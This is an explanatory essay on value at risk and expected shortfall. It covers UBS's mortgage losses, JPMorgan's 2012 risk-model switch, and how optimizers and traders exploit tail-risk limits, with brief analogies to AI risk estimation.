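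More detailed price histories would not necessarily have helped. According to The Sunday Telegraph (2008), UBS added histories in 2004 that followed mortgage-backed securities and similar products more closely, and its reported VaR fell. UBS attributed the fall partly to its growing holdings of highly rated securities, which would be expected to lower VaR if the new histories also came from calm years.

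The hedges then removed most of the measured risk that remained. The bank's main hedge was the AMPS trade (short for "Amplified Mortgage Portfolio"), in which UBS paid another firm to cover losses on a group of positions up to a limit, typically 2% to 4% of their face value. On $1 billion of tranches with 3% protection, the other firm would pay for the first $30 million of losses. UBS would lose nothing if the tranches lost 2% of their value, but $370 million if they lost 40%.

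UBS nevertheless treated these positions as fully hedged and reported them as zero, so they appeared neither in VaR nor in the summaries that senior managers read. By the end of 2007, positions with AMPS hedges accounted for about 63% of the super senior losses.

The 2% to 4% figure and VaR both came from statistical analysis of past price movements, so the hedge covered roughly the range of losses the model could produce. Even if UBS had run both the tranches and the hedge through its VaR model, the resulting VaR would probably have been close to zero. A risk controller who checked the hedge against the model would have found them consistent, because both relied on data from the same calm years.

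In the other hedge, the NegBasis ("negative basis") trade, UBS bought insurance on an individual CDO tranche, mostly from monolines, companies that specialize in insuring bonds. This could cover the whole loss, but only if the insurer could pay, and an insurer that has guaranteed many CDOs is weakest when CDOs are collapsing. UBS reported that at the end of 2008 it had monoline insurance on $9.1 billion of CDOs linked to American mortgages, which were by then worth $1.7 billion. The insurance would have been worth $7.4 billion if the insurers were certain to pay in full, but UBS doubted that they would and valued it at $2.8 billion.

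Stress tests, which estimate the loss in an imagined disaster, should have backed up value at risk, but UBS had rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic, and the real shocks were far larger than any it had tested. The Sunday Telegraph describes a 2002 test that assumed American property prices fell by 20% to 30%. The estimated loss was only $500 million on $25 billion of mortgage positions, or 2%. Risk managers also warned that year that selling the positions might take six months to a year. A UBS spokesman replied that the securities behind the later losses dated from 2006 and 2007. In 2007, the CDO desk believed it could sell about $50 billion of super senior tranches at short notice.

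Expected shortfall would not have exposed the problem, because with the same price histories and the same netting it would also have been tiny.

### Good faith and bad incentives

In late May 2007, the managers of UBS's fixed-income business set out their plans in an internal "White Paper". They still expected considerable growth in securitization, which they noted would require substantially higher VaR limits. Some competitors had started to cut back in the third quarter of 2006. According to The Economist, UBS's chairman and chief executive did not receive a full picture of the bank's subprime holdings until 6 August 2007.

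The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers had deliberately harmed the bank, or had knowingly taken incalculable risks solely to earn higher bonuses. Nor did it find that risk controllers had recognized the danger and ignored it. This does not rule out bonuses as one motive among several, and UBS acknowledged that its pay system rewarded short-term profits, according to a summary in *UBS report lists failures in risk management*. But the managers' behaviour fits the commission's finding. In the second quarter of 2007 they added more super senior tranches and considered asking for higher limits so that they could add more, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had expected the securities to collapse.

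However, people acting in good faith can still game a measure in the broader sense that includes the effects of optimization. UBS's board had set ambitious profit targets for the investment bank but remained conservative about risk. Senior managers repeatedly turned down requests for higher limits and for particular deals in leveraged finance (lending to companies that already have large debts). Super senior tranches met much less resistance. They used little VaR and little capital, they cost no more to fund than safer assets, and until mid-2007 UBS set no hard limit on the size of the balance sheet. A manager who honestly tried to meet the profit target within these rules would tend to buy assets that counted as safe under them, including some that were not safe.

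The regulator did not put the argument quite this way. It listed the funding terms, the missing limits and the faulty risk estimates among many weaknesses, and accepted that bad luck played some role. Some of the people it interviewed denied that the growth targets conflicted with the limits. Still, the argument explains why such a large position built up in an asset with almost no measured risk, which a simple modelling error does not. A mistake that might have been small becomes large because it makes an asset look like a bargain, as with the program that picks loans under a VaR limit.

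### Exceptions at other banks

UBS had the most exceptions of the banks that *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, a 2007 article on Risk.net, compared for the third quarter of that year. The banks used different tail levels, so the raw counts are misleading without the number that a correct model would produce in a quarter of about 63 trading days:

| Bank | Tail level | Exceptions | Expected |
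|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 1% | 16 | 0.6 |
| Credit Suisse | 1% | 7 | 0.6 |
| Bear Stearns | 5% | 10 | 3.2 |
| Goldman Sachs | 5% | 5 | 3.2 |
| Lehman Brothers | 5% | 3 | 3.2 |

Goldman's five exceptions were not remarkable, since a correct model would produce five or more in about 20% of quarters. Lehman had almost exactly the expected number of exceptions and went bankrupt a year later. *Exceptions to the rule*, another Risk.net article, concluded that exceptions could not predict which banks would fail. This is not surprising, because an exception count covers daily trading losses, not a bank's ability to keep borrowing.

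At UBS, a correct model would have produced about 21 exceptions between the start of 1999 and the middle of 2007, but the bank had none. It then had 29 in the rest of 2007 and 50 in 2008, even though it had removed the super senior tranches and other illiquid mortgage positions from the calculation on 1 January 2008. *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue* quotes the bank's explanation that VaR was "neither an adequate measure of the risks in such illiquid positions" nor a suitable way to control them.

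The 50 exceptions therefore point to a wider problem with the model. Five years contain about 1,250 trading days, so VaR at the worst-1% level is near the 12th- or 13th-worst result. When markets become much more volatile, about a dozen very bad days must pass before the new conditions determine VaR, and if conditions keep getting worse, VaR continues to lag.

### Twenty-five standard deviations

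By August 2007, Goldman's GEO hedge fund was down 27% for the year. David Viniar, the bank's finance chief, said the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) took the remark literally and calculated how unlikely such moves would be.

On a bell curve, the chance of a fall that large on any given day is about 3 in 10¹³⁸, roughly the chance of winning 21 or 22 lotteries in a row at odds of 1 in 2.5 million each. One commentator had joked that by Goldman's models such things should happen once in 100,000 years, which greatly overstates their likelihood under a bell curve. A once-in-100,000-years daily fall would be only about 5.4 standard deviations.

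The figure of 25 standard deviations makes more sense as a measure of how wrong the model was. Under the fat-tailed distribution used earlier for the under-reporting bank (Student's *t* with four degrees of freedom), a fall that large happens about once in 2,000 years. That is still much too rare to happen several days in a row, so the model must also have underestimated the standard deviation. If its estimate was too small by a factor of ten, the falls were really 2.5 standard deviations, which even a bell curve produces once or twice a year.

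Viniar may only have meant that the moves were very large. But Cook's *Table of normal tail probabilities* has good advice for anyone who means the phrase literally, which is to question the model when something happens that was astronomically unlikely under it.

### Five American banks before and during the crisis

Counts from company reports cover only a few banks and omit the size of the errors. O'Brien and Szerszen had confidential daily figures from five large American banks, all of which calculated VaR at the 1% level. Before June 2007, the banks' average VaR was about twice the loss actually exceeded on 1% of days. During the crisis, it was 40% to 70% of that loss at three banks and no more than 30% at the other two. Losses exceeded VaR on 2.7% to 4% of crisis days at the first three banks, and on 5% and 10% at the other two. Over the whole period, the share of days when losses exceeded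 VaR was not significantly different from 1% at four of the five banks, although nearly all of those days fell in the crisis.

VaR's main fault was that it changed too slowly. Trading results varied mostly within quarters, while VaR varied mostly over longer periods. The banks used between one and five years of past prices and added the newest prices to their models about a month late on average. Historical simulation alone does not explain the difference between the banks, since two of the three better ones used it in its standard form, as did one of the two worse ones.

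O'Brien and Szerszen also tested a GARCH model, which raises its estimate of volatility soon after large gains or losses. Using only each bank's past trading results, it had fewer exceptions in the crisis than the banks' own models, and its exceptions did not cluster. But there were still too many, and the model overreacted to single bad days. The banks' VaR better predicted how widely the next day's results would swing, so a bank could apparently tell a riskier day from a safer one and still get the overall level of risk badly wrong.

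Estimates of ES did no better than VaR during the crisis. A version based on extreme value theory came reasonably close to the average loss on exception days before the crisis, but was too low during it. O'Brien and Szerszen (2017) reported in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* that the banks went back to setting VaR too high after the crisis.

### What the failure required

Any bank that relies on a few years of history will be slow to notice a crisis, and forced selling in 2008 pushed some prices further than any history could have suggested. UBS's losses on super senior tranches also had other causes. The relevant data contained no housing collapse, and because new, riskier securities were rated AAA, the bank judged them by the record of older, safer ones. Its hedges and stress tests relied on similar evidence, so they reinforced the error. The tranches earned a small, steady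 profit until mid-2007, so backtesting could not reveal the problem before then.

These conditions can arise without dishonest traders. They can also arise in an AI system that learns to estimate tail risk, if its training data lack the failure that matters and its developers test it on the same kind of data.

UBS also had little besides a mistaken risk estimate to limit the position's growth. At the loss rate on its $50 billion position, a $1 billion holding would have lost about $430 million, which would have been embarrassing but not disastrous for a bank of its size. A cap on the face value of the tranches would have limited the losses even without a better model of the housing market, but most of UBS's business lines had no such cap. When UBS took its mortgage positions out of VaR in January 2008, it began to control their volume directly.

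## JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss and the change of its risk model

JPMorgan had a warning from its risk model before its 2012 trading loss, unlike UBS before its mortgage losses four years earlier, but JPMorgan replaced the model. In January 2012, VaR at one of the bank's units rose above its limit while traders there were adding to their positions. The unit switched to a new model that halved its VaR overnight, and the positions kept growing. By the end of the year, those positions had lost at least $6.2 billion.

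Newspapers called the head trader, Bruno Iksil, the "London Whale" because his trades were large enough to move market prices. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' report on the loss, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), draws on nearly 90,000 documents and more than 200 recorded calls and message exchanges, but Iksil and three colleagues from the London office refused to be interviewed.

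### Why the portfolio grew

The unit was the Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested about $350 billion of the bank's excess deposits. In 2006 it began to trade credit derivatives, contracts that work like insurance on companies' debts. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if the company defaults. Most of the CIO's contracts covered groups of companies, or ranked slices of those groups, like the tranches of a CDO. The contracts' prices change daily as investors revise their views about defaults. The buyer gains when the companies' prospects worsen, and the seller gains when they improve.

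JPMorgan described the portfolio as a hedge that would pay off in a credit crisis, when the bank's other assets would be losing money. But the bank could not produce records showing which assets the portfolio protected or how it had chosen the portfolio's size. During 2011, the amount of debt the portfolio covered, after netting, rose from $4 billion to $51 billion.

In December 2011, senior managers told the CIO to reduce its risk-weighted assets. Riskier assets count for more in this total, which determines how much capital a bank must hold. The obvious way to reduce it was to close some positions, but the traders estimated that this would cost between $400 million and $516 million. Ina Drew, the head of the CIO, asked whether they could avoid a "fire sale". The traders proposed keeping the protection they had bought and selling other protection to offset it, which would also bring in premiums.

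The two sides did not cancel out, because they covered different companies over different periods. The portfolio became larger and riskier, and its risk-weighted assets rose. By the end of March 2012 the portfolio had become a net seller of protection, so it would have lost money in the kind of crisis it was supposed to guard against.

### January 2012

The CIO had a limit of $95 million on its one-day VaR at the worst-5% level. In mid-January it exceeded this limit, and for four days it also pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit. JPMorgan's rules required a unit over its limit to reduce its exposure immediately unless the responsible managers granted a one-off exception. The managers granted exceptions. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, temporarily raised the bank's limit to $140 million, and Drew raised the CIO's to $105 million.

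The exception allowed time for a new model. The record of the subcommittee's March 2013 hearing, also titled *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, lists emails from that week containing predictions that the model would cut the CIO's VaR by 44%, to $57 million. In one, a manager wrote of the need to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation".

By 27 January the CIO was over its temporary limit as well. Keith Stephan, its chief market risk officer in London, reported that VaR was rising by about $1 million for every $1 billion added to the main American position. This should have raised doubts about the strategy, because trades that offset the old positions would have lowered VaR. Stephan expected the new model to take over the following Monday and said that "limit issues should therefore cease".

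The bank's Model Review Group approved the model that Monday, 30 January, and the bank applied it to the figures for 27 January. VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million:

| Date in 2012 | CIO's VaR, new model | CIO's VaR, old model |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | $66 million | $132 million |
| 6 April | $68 million | $192 million |

Between these dates VaR rose by 45% under the old model but hardly moved under the new one.

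The bank left its VaR limit at $95 million after changing the model. On the day of the switch, a dollar of VaR under the new model corresponded to two dollars under the old one, so an equally strict limit would have been about $47.5 million. JPMorgan told the subcommittee that a reduction to $70 million had been recommended, but even that would have allowed as much risk as a $140 million limit under the old model. Drew explained to the subcommittee that the limit had not been lowered because "everything can't happen at once".

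Iksil wrote in March that the need to reduce VaR and risk-weighted assets had kept him from taking as large a position in January as he wanted. The day after the approval, he told his supervisor that he had set up the portfolio to earn premiums by taking credit risk. In March the traders sold protection on another $40 billion of debt. On 23 March Drew ordered them to stop trading. By the end of the month the portfolio covered $157 billion, three times its size at the start of the year.

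The reported loss was $719 million at the end of March, $2 billion when JPMorgan disclosed it on 10 May, $4.4 billion at the end of June and at least $6.2 billion by December. On 10 May the bank also withdrew the new model and went back to the old one.

The change of model also misled investors. In April the bank reported a first-quarter VaR of $67 million for the CIO, only $3 million more than in the previous quarter, without mentioning that it had changed the calculation. In its May filing, it raised the figure to $129 million. JPMorgan later argued that it did not have to disclose the change earlier because it had gone back to the old model before the May filing, according to a news report quoted in Better Markets' *JPMorgan tells SEC new VaR model didn't require prior disclosure*.

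### Faults in the new model

Patrick Hagan, the CIO's lead quantitative analyst, built the model in about two months. It ran on spreadsheets, and staff entered the trading data by hand. The Model Review Group noted that this made it "error prone" and asked for a plan to fix the problems, but approved the model before anyone had carried out the plan, which was never completed. The bank also never upgraded its computer systems to automate the calculation, as CFO magazine pointed out.

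JPMorgan's own task force, whose January 2013 report is reprinted in the hearing record, found a mistake in one of the formulas. To measure how much a rate had changed, the spreadsheet should have divided the difference between the new rate and the old one by their average. It divided by their sum:

$$\frac{\text{new}-\text{old}}{(\text{new}+\text{old})/2}\quad\text{became}\quad\frac{\text{new}-\text{old}}{\text{new}+\text{old}}$$

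If a rate rose from 100 to 104, the correct result was 3.9%, but the spreadsheet gave 2.0%. It divided by the sum of the two rates instead of their average, which is half as large, so every change came out at half its real size and markets looked half as volatile as they were. The task force thought the error had probably lowered VaR, but could not tell by how much or whether it affected every instrument, so the error may not explain the whole 50% fall.

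Running both models side by side for a few months would normally have exposed a problem of this size. The task force found that the Model Review Group had not compared the two models' results, and had done only limited backtesting because the CIO lacked the data for more. Hagan could also have warned of the problem. When investigators showed him the forecast of a 44% fall, he said the traders had been "dreaming", and he was very surprised to learn that the actual fall was 50%.

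The CIO had reason to complain about the old model. Hagan told the subcommittee that the bank had had no exceptions in the previous year. A correct model at the worst-5% level should produce 12 or 13 in 250 days, and if exceptions are independent, the chance of none is about 1 in 370,000. The old model was almost certainly too cautious for that year. But many banks' VaR estimates had been too high before 2007 and far too low soon afterwards, so one calm year was poor evidence for halving VaR.

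### Warnings from other measures

The portfolio breached all four of the CIO's other kinds of risk limit or loss threshold in the first quarter of 2012. The bank counted six breaches in the last quarter of 2011, 170 in the next quarter and another 160 in April alone. One limit capped the loss from a 0.01-percentage-point rise in the cost of protection. The portfolio exceeded it for 71 trading days in a row, eventually by more than 1,000%. When Drew heard about this limit in February, she replied that she had "no memory" of it and that it was outdated.

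The clearest warning came from the Comprehensive Risk Measure, which estimated the loss that the portfolio had a 1% chance of exceeding over a year. JPMorgan used it to calculate capital, not for daily risk management. At the end of February it showed a possible loss of $6.3 billion, more than four times the figure from less than seven weeks earlier. Peter Weiland, a senior risk manager at the CIO, wrote that the results looked like "garbage". The CIO's own models put the loss far below $2 billion. The head of the research group behind the measure replied that the CIO had added $33 billion of positions since January, a figure the CIO disputed.

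Senator Carl Levin, the subcommittee's chairman, cites the projection in *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules*, a 2013 letter to bank regulators, as evidence that risk models can be accurate. Weiland also told the hearing that the projection had proved right. But its match with the final loss is partly luck. The measure gave a loss that the portfolio should exceed in only one year in a hundred, and credit markets in 2012 were fairly calm. The traders also added many billions of dollars of positions after February.

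If anything, a loss of $6.2 billion in such a year suggests that the measure was too low. It may have underestimated how hard the positions would be to sell, since by April the CIO's position in the main American index equalled 10 to 15 days of all trading in it. Still, the measure had the right order of magnitude and rose sharply while there was time to act, since the largest purchases came in the second half of March.

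The bank's regulator, the OCC, also received warnings that it did not question at the time. JPMorgan's routine reports to the OCC showed the limit breaches, and the OCC learned by email in advance that the new model would cut VaR by 44%.

### Lowering the capital requirement

The January switch changed the VaR that JPMorgan used for its internal limits and public reports. The CIO was also trying to change the models that determined its capital requirements. In December 2011 Javier Martin-Artajo, Iksil's supervisor, sent Drew a plan for reducing risk-weighted assets. He estimated that changes to three models would cut them by $7 billion, while changes to the positions would cut them by $2 billion. Of the $7 billion, $5 billion was to come from changing the Comprehensive Risk Measure, which produced the $6.3 billion warning two months later.

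A month later, a presentation for Drew put the portfolio's risk-weighted assets at $40.3 billion under the bank's model and $20.9 billion under a model the CIO was developing. Hagan had supplied the second figure, but he told the subcommittee that he considered it unrealistic because it assumed changes the bank might not accept.

In March, Hagan proposed another method in an email with the subject line "Optimizing regulatory capital". The capital rules applied the Comprehensive Risk Measure to credit derivatives in one trading book and a separate charge to those in another. Hagan suggested treating the division as "a matter of labeling" and letting a computer find the split with the lowest total capital requirement.

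Suppose one position would cost 10 in capital in the first book and 6 in the second, while another would cost 5 in the first and 9 in the second. Putting both in the same book costs 15 either way, but putting each where it is cheaper costs 11. The bank's holdings, and therefore its risk, are the same in all three cases. (Real charges also depend on how positions within a book offset each other, which is why finding the best split takes a search.)

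Colleagues told Hagan not to put such ideas in emails, but the bank's analysts helped him carry out the plan. The analysts let the CIO choose the initial split to minimize capital, then required existing positions to stay where they were. Hagan defended the idea by calling the capital formula "immensely arbitrary". The rules did contain several multipliers of three whose exact size had little scientific basis. But an arbitrary formula is at least as open to exploitation as a principled one, and the plan would have left less capital to cover losses without making losses less likely.

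### Prices that hid losses

The traders could also influence the size of their reported losses. The market price of a credit derivative at any moment is a range, from what dealers will pay to what they will charge. In early January the CIO valued its positions near the middle of this range, but as losses grew, it began to choose prices at the favourable end. For five days in March, Julien Grout, the junior trader who entered the prices, kept a spreadsheet of the difference between the CIO's valuations and midpoint prices. By 16 March the CIO had reported losses of $161 million on the portfolio for the year. At midpoint prices, the losses would have been $593 million.

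In May, the bank's controller concluded that the CIO's prices were "consistent with industry practices". The firms on the other side of the trades disagreed, and disputes over how much collateral JPMorgan owed them reached $690 million. In July, after investigators heard recordings of the traders disparaging their own prices, the bank added $660 million to its reported first-quarter loss.

A desk that influences both its risk model and the prices used to value its positions can make a bad model look accurate, because a backtest compares VaR with reported losses. On 10 April the CIO first reported a daily loss of $6 million. Ninety minutes later, after an argument between two traders, it changed the figure to $400 million. With VaR at about $68 million, the first figure would have looked like an ordinary day's loss, but the second was nearly six times VaR.

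### Error or motive

JPMorgan told the subcommittee that it had not changed the VaR model to give traders more room. Its task force said the CIO had developed the model to comply with new capital rules, and blamed the model's problems on poor execution and review. Michael Cavanagh, who led the task force, cited "sloppy implementation" and calculation mistakes, according to International Business Times UK's *JP Morgan Earnings*. The bank did accept that incentives contributed to the wider loss. It found that the trouble began with a misguided attempt to cut risk-weighted assets without giving up profits, according to Risk.net's *JP Morgan report confirms RWA reduction led to CIO loss*.

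Harvey Pitt, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, had doubts about a review that the bank's own employees had directed. He told Fortune (*JPMorgan's London Whale review*, 2013) that the reviewers should have worked out how the bank came to dismantle the models that were supposed to protect it.

The subcommittee concluded that the model was rushed to approval out of a desire to end the limit breach and obtain a much lower VaR. The documents strongly support this conclusion. Martin-Artajo had asked Hagan in the summer of 2011 for VaR models that would produce lower figures, and the January 2012 emails treat the expected fall in VaR as the solution to the breach. Dimon told Congress that the new model had allowed the traders to take more risk.

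Although everyone at the CIO wanted a lower VaR, the subcommittee did not accuse anyone of planting the spreadsheet error, and Hagan's surprise suggests that he did not know how far VaR had fallen. Several people at the CIO seem to have sincerely believed that the old model overstated their risk. Mistakes probably made VaR lower than the designers intended, and nobody at the CIO had much reason to look for them because the lower figure was welcome.

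### Who checked what

An analyst in the CIO designed the model meant to restrain its traders, and the traders' managers pressed for its approval. The Model Review Group was formally independent but had little power. The OCC later found that JPMorgan was using 40 VaR models that the group had rejected, and that the group sometimes approved models despite finding serious flaws. In September 2012 the bank introduced another model, which lowered VaR by about 20%. By April 2013 it was using at least its fourth model for the portfolio since January 2012, according to a news report quoted in Better Markets' *JPMorgan switches risk model again after whale loss*. Some of these changes may have been real improvements, but the review group's weakness makes that hard to judge from outside.

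The bank also checked its risk results unevenly. The CIO's managers and analysts questioned the data and the model within days when the Comprehensive Risk Measure jumped, but the subcommittee found no sign that the Model Review Group had asked why VaR fell by half.

Uneven checking can bias a model even if its errors are random. Suppose a team makes 100 mistakes, half raising the risk estimate and half lowering it. If the team corrects 90% of the mistakes that raise the estimate but only 10% of those that lower it, 50 mistakes remain, and 45 of them make the risk look too small. Begley and colleagues' evidence that banks under-report risk when capital is scarce could reflect uneven checking as well as deliberate choices. AI developers could introduce the same bias by debugging a cost model mainly when it makes their system look harmful.

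## What an optimizer does with a tail-risk limit

Uneven checking depends on people wanting a lower risk figure. An optimizer can make the figure too low even when nobody wants that, as the program that chose loans under a VaR limit did. A contract with a rare loss shows how large the error can become, under ES as well as VaR.

### A contract with a rare loss

Suppose a bank can sell a contract for 1 that has a 0.8% chance of requiring it to pay out 100. The bank keeps the 1 either way, so it gains 1 or loses 99, for an average gain of 0.2. All copies of the contract pay out in the same event. A program that maximizes average profit will sell as many copies as the limit allows.

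At the worst-1% level, the contract's VaR is a gain of 1, because the loss occurs in fewer than 1% of cases. Ten thousand copies have a VaR of a 10,000 gain but lose 990,000 if the event happens. A VaR limit, however strict, therefore allows any number of copies.

An ES limit does stop the program. If the loss has probability *p*, and *p* is no greater than the tail level *a*, the tail consists of the loss and some ordinary cases that earn 1:

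$$\mathrm{ES}_a = \frac{99p - (a-p)}{a} = \frac{100p}{a} - 1$$

With *p* at 0.8% and *a* at 1%, this gives a loss of 79. A bank with an ES limit of 790 can sell ten copies. But the bank has to estimate *p*, and the number of copies it may sell depends heavily on the estimate:

| Estimated probability of loss | Estimated ES per copy | Copies allowed | True ES of the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (correct) | 79 | 10 | 790 |
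| 0.4% | 39 | 20 | 1,580 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 87 | 6,873 |
| 0.02% | 1 | 790 | 62,410 |
| 0.008% | −0.2 (a gain) | no limit | no limit |

In the last row the ES limit fails as completely as the VaR limit. Doubling a position doubles its ES, so if the ES of one copy is a gain, the ES of a million copies is a larger gain. ES is a gain whenever the estimated probability of the loss is below 0.01%, because the ordinary cases in the tail then outweigh the loss. If the contract runs for a year, 0.8% means one loss in 125 years and 0.008% means one in 12,500 years, and no bank has records long enough to distinguish the two.

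Wang gives two real positions of this kind. One is UBS's holding of AAA-rated CDOs, which grew more than tenfold between February 2006 and September 2007. The other is the protection that the insurer AIG sold on super senior tranches. In August 2007 the head of the unit responsible could not imagine a reasonable scenario of "losing one dollar in any of those transactions".

### Larger losses under a VaR limit

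The contract shows that a VaR limit can fail to reduce risk. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) proves that it can also increase the worst losses of an ordinary investor who dislikes risk. The investor in the paper trades shares and bonds up to a fixed date and tries to maximize the expected utility of their final wealth. (Utility measures how much an amount of money is worth to someone. For a person who dislikes risk, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before.) Under the limit, the probability that final wealth falls below a floor, such as 90% of the starting amount, must not exceed a set level.

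The best strategy divides the possible outcomes into three groups. In good markets the investor does nothing special. In moderately bad markets the investor buys just enough protection to finish exactly at the floor. In the worst markets, whose total probability equals the tail level, the investor buys no protection, because protection costs most there and the limit restricts only how often wealth falls below the floor, not how far.

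An investor with a VaR limit has to pay for protection in moderately bad markets, which leaves them with less wealth in all other markets. They therefore lose more in a crash than they would without the limit. As the market falls towards the point where protection stops, they may also hold more shares than an investor with no limit, in the hope of getting back to the floor.

Across the cases that Basak and Shapiro calculated, losses in the worst markets were only 1% to 10% larger with a VaR limit than with no limit. But losses under the VaR limit were often two to ten times as large as under a limit on the average size of losses below the floor, a measure related to ES.

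The model assumes that prices move smoothly and that the investor knows the true probabilities and can buy or sell protection against any outcome. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* finds that if prices can jump, the investor buys fuller protection and the problem becomes milder. However, an investor who underestimates the jumps breaks the VaR limit without knowing it.

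### When the model is slightly wrong

Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2019), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, dropped the assumption that the investor knows the true probabilities. Their investor has a model *X* of the world and chooses the position *g* with the lowest measured risk under that model. The world actually follows *Z*. With *R* for the risk measure, the error that matters to a regulator is the actual risk of the chosen position minus its perceived risk:

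$$R(g_X(Z)) - R(g_X(X))$$

They call a measure robust if this gap shrinks to zero as the true world *Z* gets closer to the model *X*. If several positions tie for best, at least one must meet this condition. A measure is also not robust if no best position exists.

They tested three problems in which an investor with a fixed budget decides how much of a possible loss to keep. In the first, the position can be of any size. In the second, the remaining loss must lie between zero and the original loss, and in the third, between zero and a fixed maximum.

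VaR fails in all three problems. When size is unrestricted, the investor can lower VaR without limit, as with the contract. In the other two, the best position has a small loss in most cases and a large loss in a set of cases whose probability exactly equals the tail level. The slightest error in that probability can then change the VaR completely. If the contract's probability of loss rises from 0.99% to 1.01%, its VaR goes from a gain of 1 to a loss of 99, while its ES rises only from 98 to 99.

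ES is robust in both restricted problems, provided that prices vary smoothly with the underlying loss and that model errors cannot hide losses of unbounded average size. When size is unrestricted, ES is robust only under a condition on market prices. At the worst-1% level, the condition is that protection against an event never costs more than 100 times its expected payout. If it costs more, an investor can sell any amount of it and still report a negative ES, so there is no best position.

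These results are a good argument for ES over VaR, but they are narrower than the word "robust" suggests. They apply to errors that shrink towards zero, and the errors in the table above are large. They also apply to an investor who minimizes risk on a budget. Banks usually maximize profit under a risk limit, and Wang lists that case among the open questions.

Adding a safety margin to VaR solves only part of the problem. Embrechts and colleagues had the investor minimize the worst VaR over all models within a certain distance of *X*. In the case they could solve, this made VaR robust, but the best position still carried a large loss with a small probability, now slightly further below VaR's cutoff.

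### Traders who do not bear the loss

The condition on prices matters because the standard textbook model of share prices, Black–Scholes, violates it. In that model, the ratio of the price of crash protection to its expected payout grows without limit as the crash becomes rarer, so the last row of the table could be correct. A contract that brings in 1 and pays out 100 with a true probability of 0.008% costs its buyer 125 times the expected payout, and its true ES is a gain of 0.2. A bank under an ES limit could therefore sell any amount of it, even if the bank's model were perfect.

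Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, studied traders who do not fear ruin enough to limit their own risk. Some people take more risk when they are facing losses, and a perfectly rational trader may do the same, because the bank bears most of a huge loss while the trader loses at most a job and a reputation. Armstrong and Brigo proved that neither an ES limit nor a VaR limit lowers the expected utility such a trader can reach, as long as the market offers protection against ever rarer events at ever higher prices relative to their probability.

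The proof uses a position that, much like the contract, makes a modest gain nearly all the time and an enormous loss very rarely. Suppose the trader's distress grows with the square root of the loss. If the loss becomes 100 times larger and 100 times rarer, its contribution to ES stays the same. But the distress is only 10 times greater and comes 100 times less often, so the expected distress falls to a tenth. The trader can repeat this step, using the money from selling protection to increase the ordinary gains, without ever reaching the limit.

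The theorem assumes that the trader can buy and sell any payoff in any amount at a fixed price. In practice, buyers would become scarce or start to doubt that the seller could pay long before the position became infinite. The theorem is better read as a warning about which way the limit pushes the trader.

Armstrong and Brigo propose a limit that penalizes large losses more than proportionally. If a bank limits the average squared loss, for example, a position ten times as large uses up a hundred times as much of the limit. A bank that underestimated the contract's probability a hundredfold would then sell ten times too many copies, rather than an unlimited number.

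Recalculating the limit often also helps. Basak and Shapiro's main result and the 2017 theorem both apply the limit once, to the outcome at a final date, while banks recalculate risk at least daily. Cuoco and co-authors found in 2008 that a VaR limit applied continuously can reduce an ordinary investor's risk-taking in all conditions, according to Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators*. (Basak and Shapiro had reported that their strategy kept its structure when the limit applied repeatedly, so the details of the repetition probably matter.)

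Armstrong and colleagues extended the analysis to traders who do not bear extreme losses. If such traders can hold only the underlying asset, a continually recalculated VaR or ES limit can restrain them by capping how much they hold at any moment. This requires that the asset's Sharpe ratio, its average return above the riskless rate divided by its volatility, is not too high. For a one-day ES limit at the worst-1% level, the threshold is an annual ratio of about 42, and even a ratio of 3 would be extraordinary. But if the traders can also use options, an ES limit becomes ineffective again, because they can keep replacing one rare-loss option with another while complying with the limit at every moment.

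### The lowest of many estimates

None of these traders makes an estimation error. A program that works from data can also get past a limit through estimation error, which requires neither an unusual contract nor an unusual trader.

Suppose 1,000 positions each have a true ES of 100. The bank estimates each one's ES separately, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. Each estimate is right on average, but the program picks the position with the lowest estimate. That estimate will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations too low, so the bank will report an ES of about 35 instead of 100.

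The size of this selection error depends on how many positions the program compares:

| Equally risky candidates | Average error of the lowest estimate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 standard errors too low |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

The selection error grows slowly as the search becomes more powerful, so a more powerful search does limited damage by itself. Better data help more, since four times as many independent observations usually halve the standard error and therefore the selection error. Mistakes shared by all the positions also reduce the selection error, because the program cannot use them to choose one position over another. But the shared mistake still affects the chosen position in full, as it did at UBS.

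Choosing the lowest estimate can still find a safer position. Suppose the true ES also varies between positions, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The lowest of 1,000 estimates will now be about 8, and the true ES of that position will be about 54. The position is much safer than average, but it would wrongly pass a limit of 20, and anyone who relied on the estimate would hold far too little capital.

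Rare losses make the problem worse because the errors do not follow a bell curve. A contract that loses with probability 0.8% has a 13% chance of showing no loss in 250 independent observations. Among 1,000 such contracts with separate loss events, about 134 will show no losses. A simple estimate from the data puts the ES of each of these at a gain of 1, and the program will choose from among them.

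### Minimizing expected shortfall with too few data

Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2009), in *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization*, measured this kind of error in a simulated market where they knew the true risk. They generated monthly returns for five assets, with averages and correlations taken from American share indices. A program then chose the mix of assets with the lowest estimated ES at the worst-1% level. They repeated this for 50 simulated histories of each length. With returns that followed a bell curve, the results, as a share of the money invested, were:

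| Months of data | Estimated ES of the chosen mix | True ES of the chosen mix |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.7% to 3.8% | 4.7% to 7.2% |
| 200 | 3.1% to 4.9% | 4.7% to 6.6% |
| 400 | 3.8% to 5.0% | 4.6% to 5.6% |

With 50 months of data, even the highest estimate was below the lowest true value. The worst 1% of 50 months is half a month, so the program was in effect minimizing the loss in the worst month of the sample. Lim and colleagues also estimated the ES of randomly drawn mixes. Those estimates were slightly too low, and optimization made the underestimate considerably larger.

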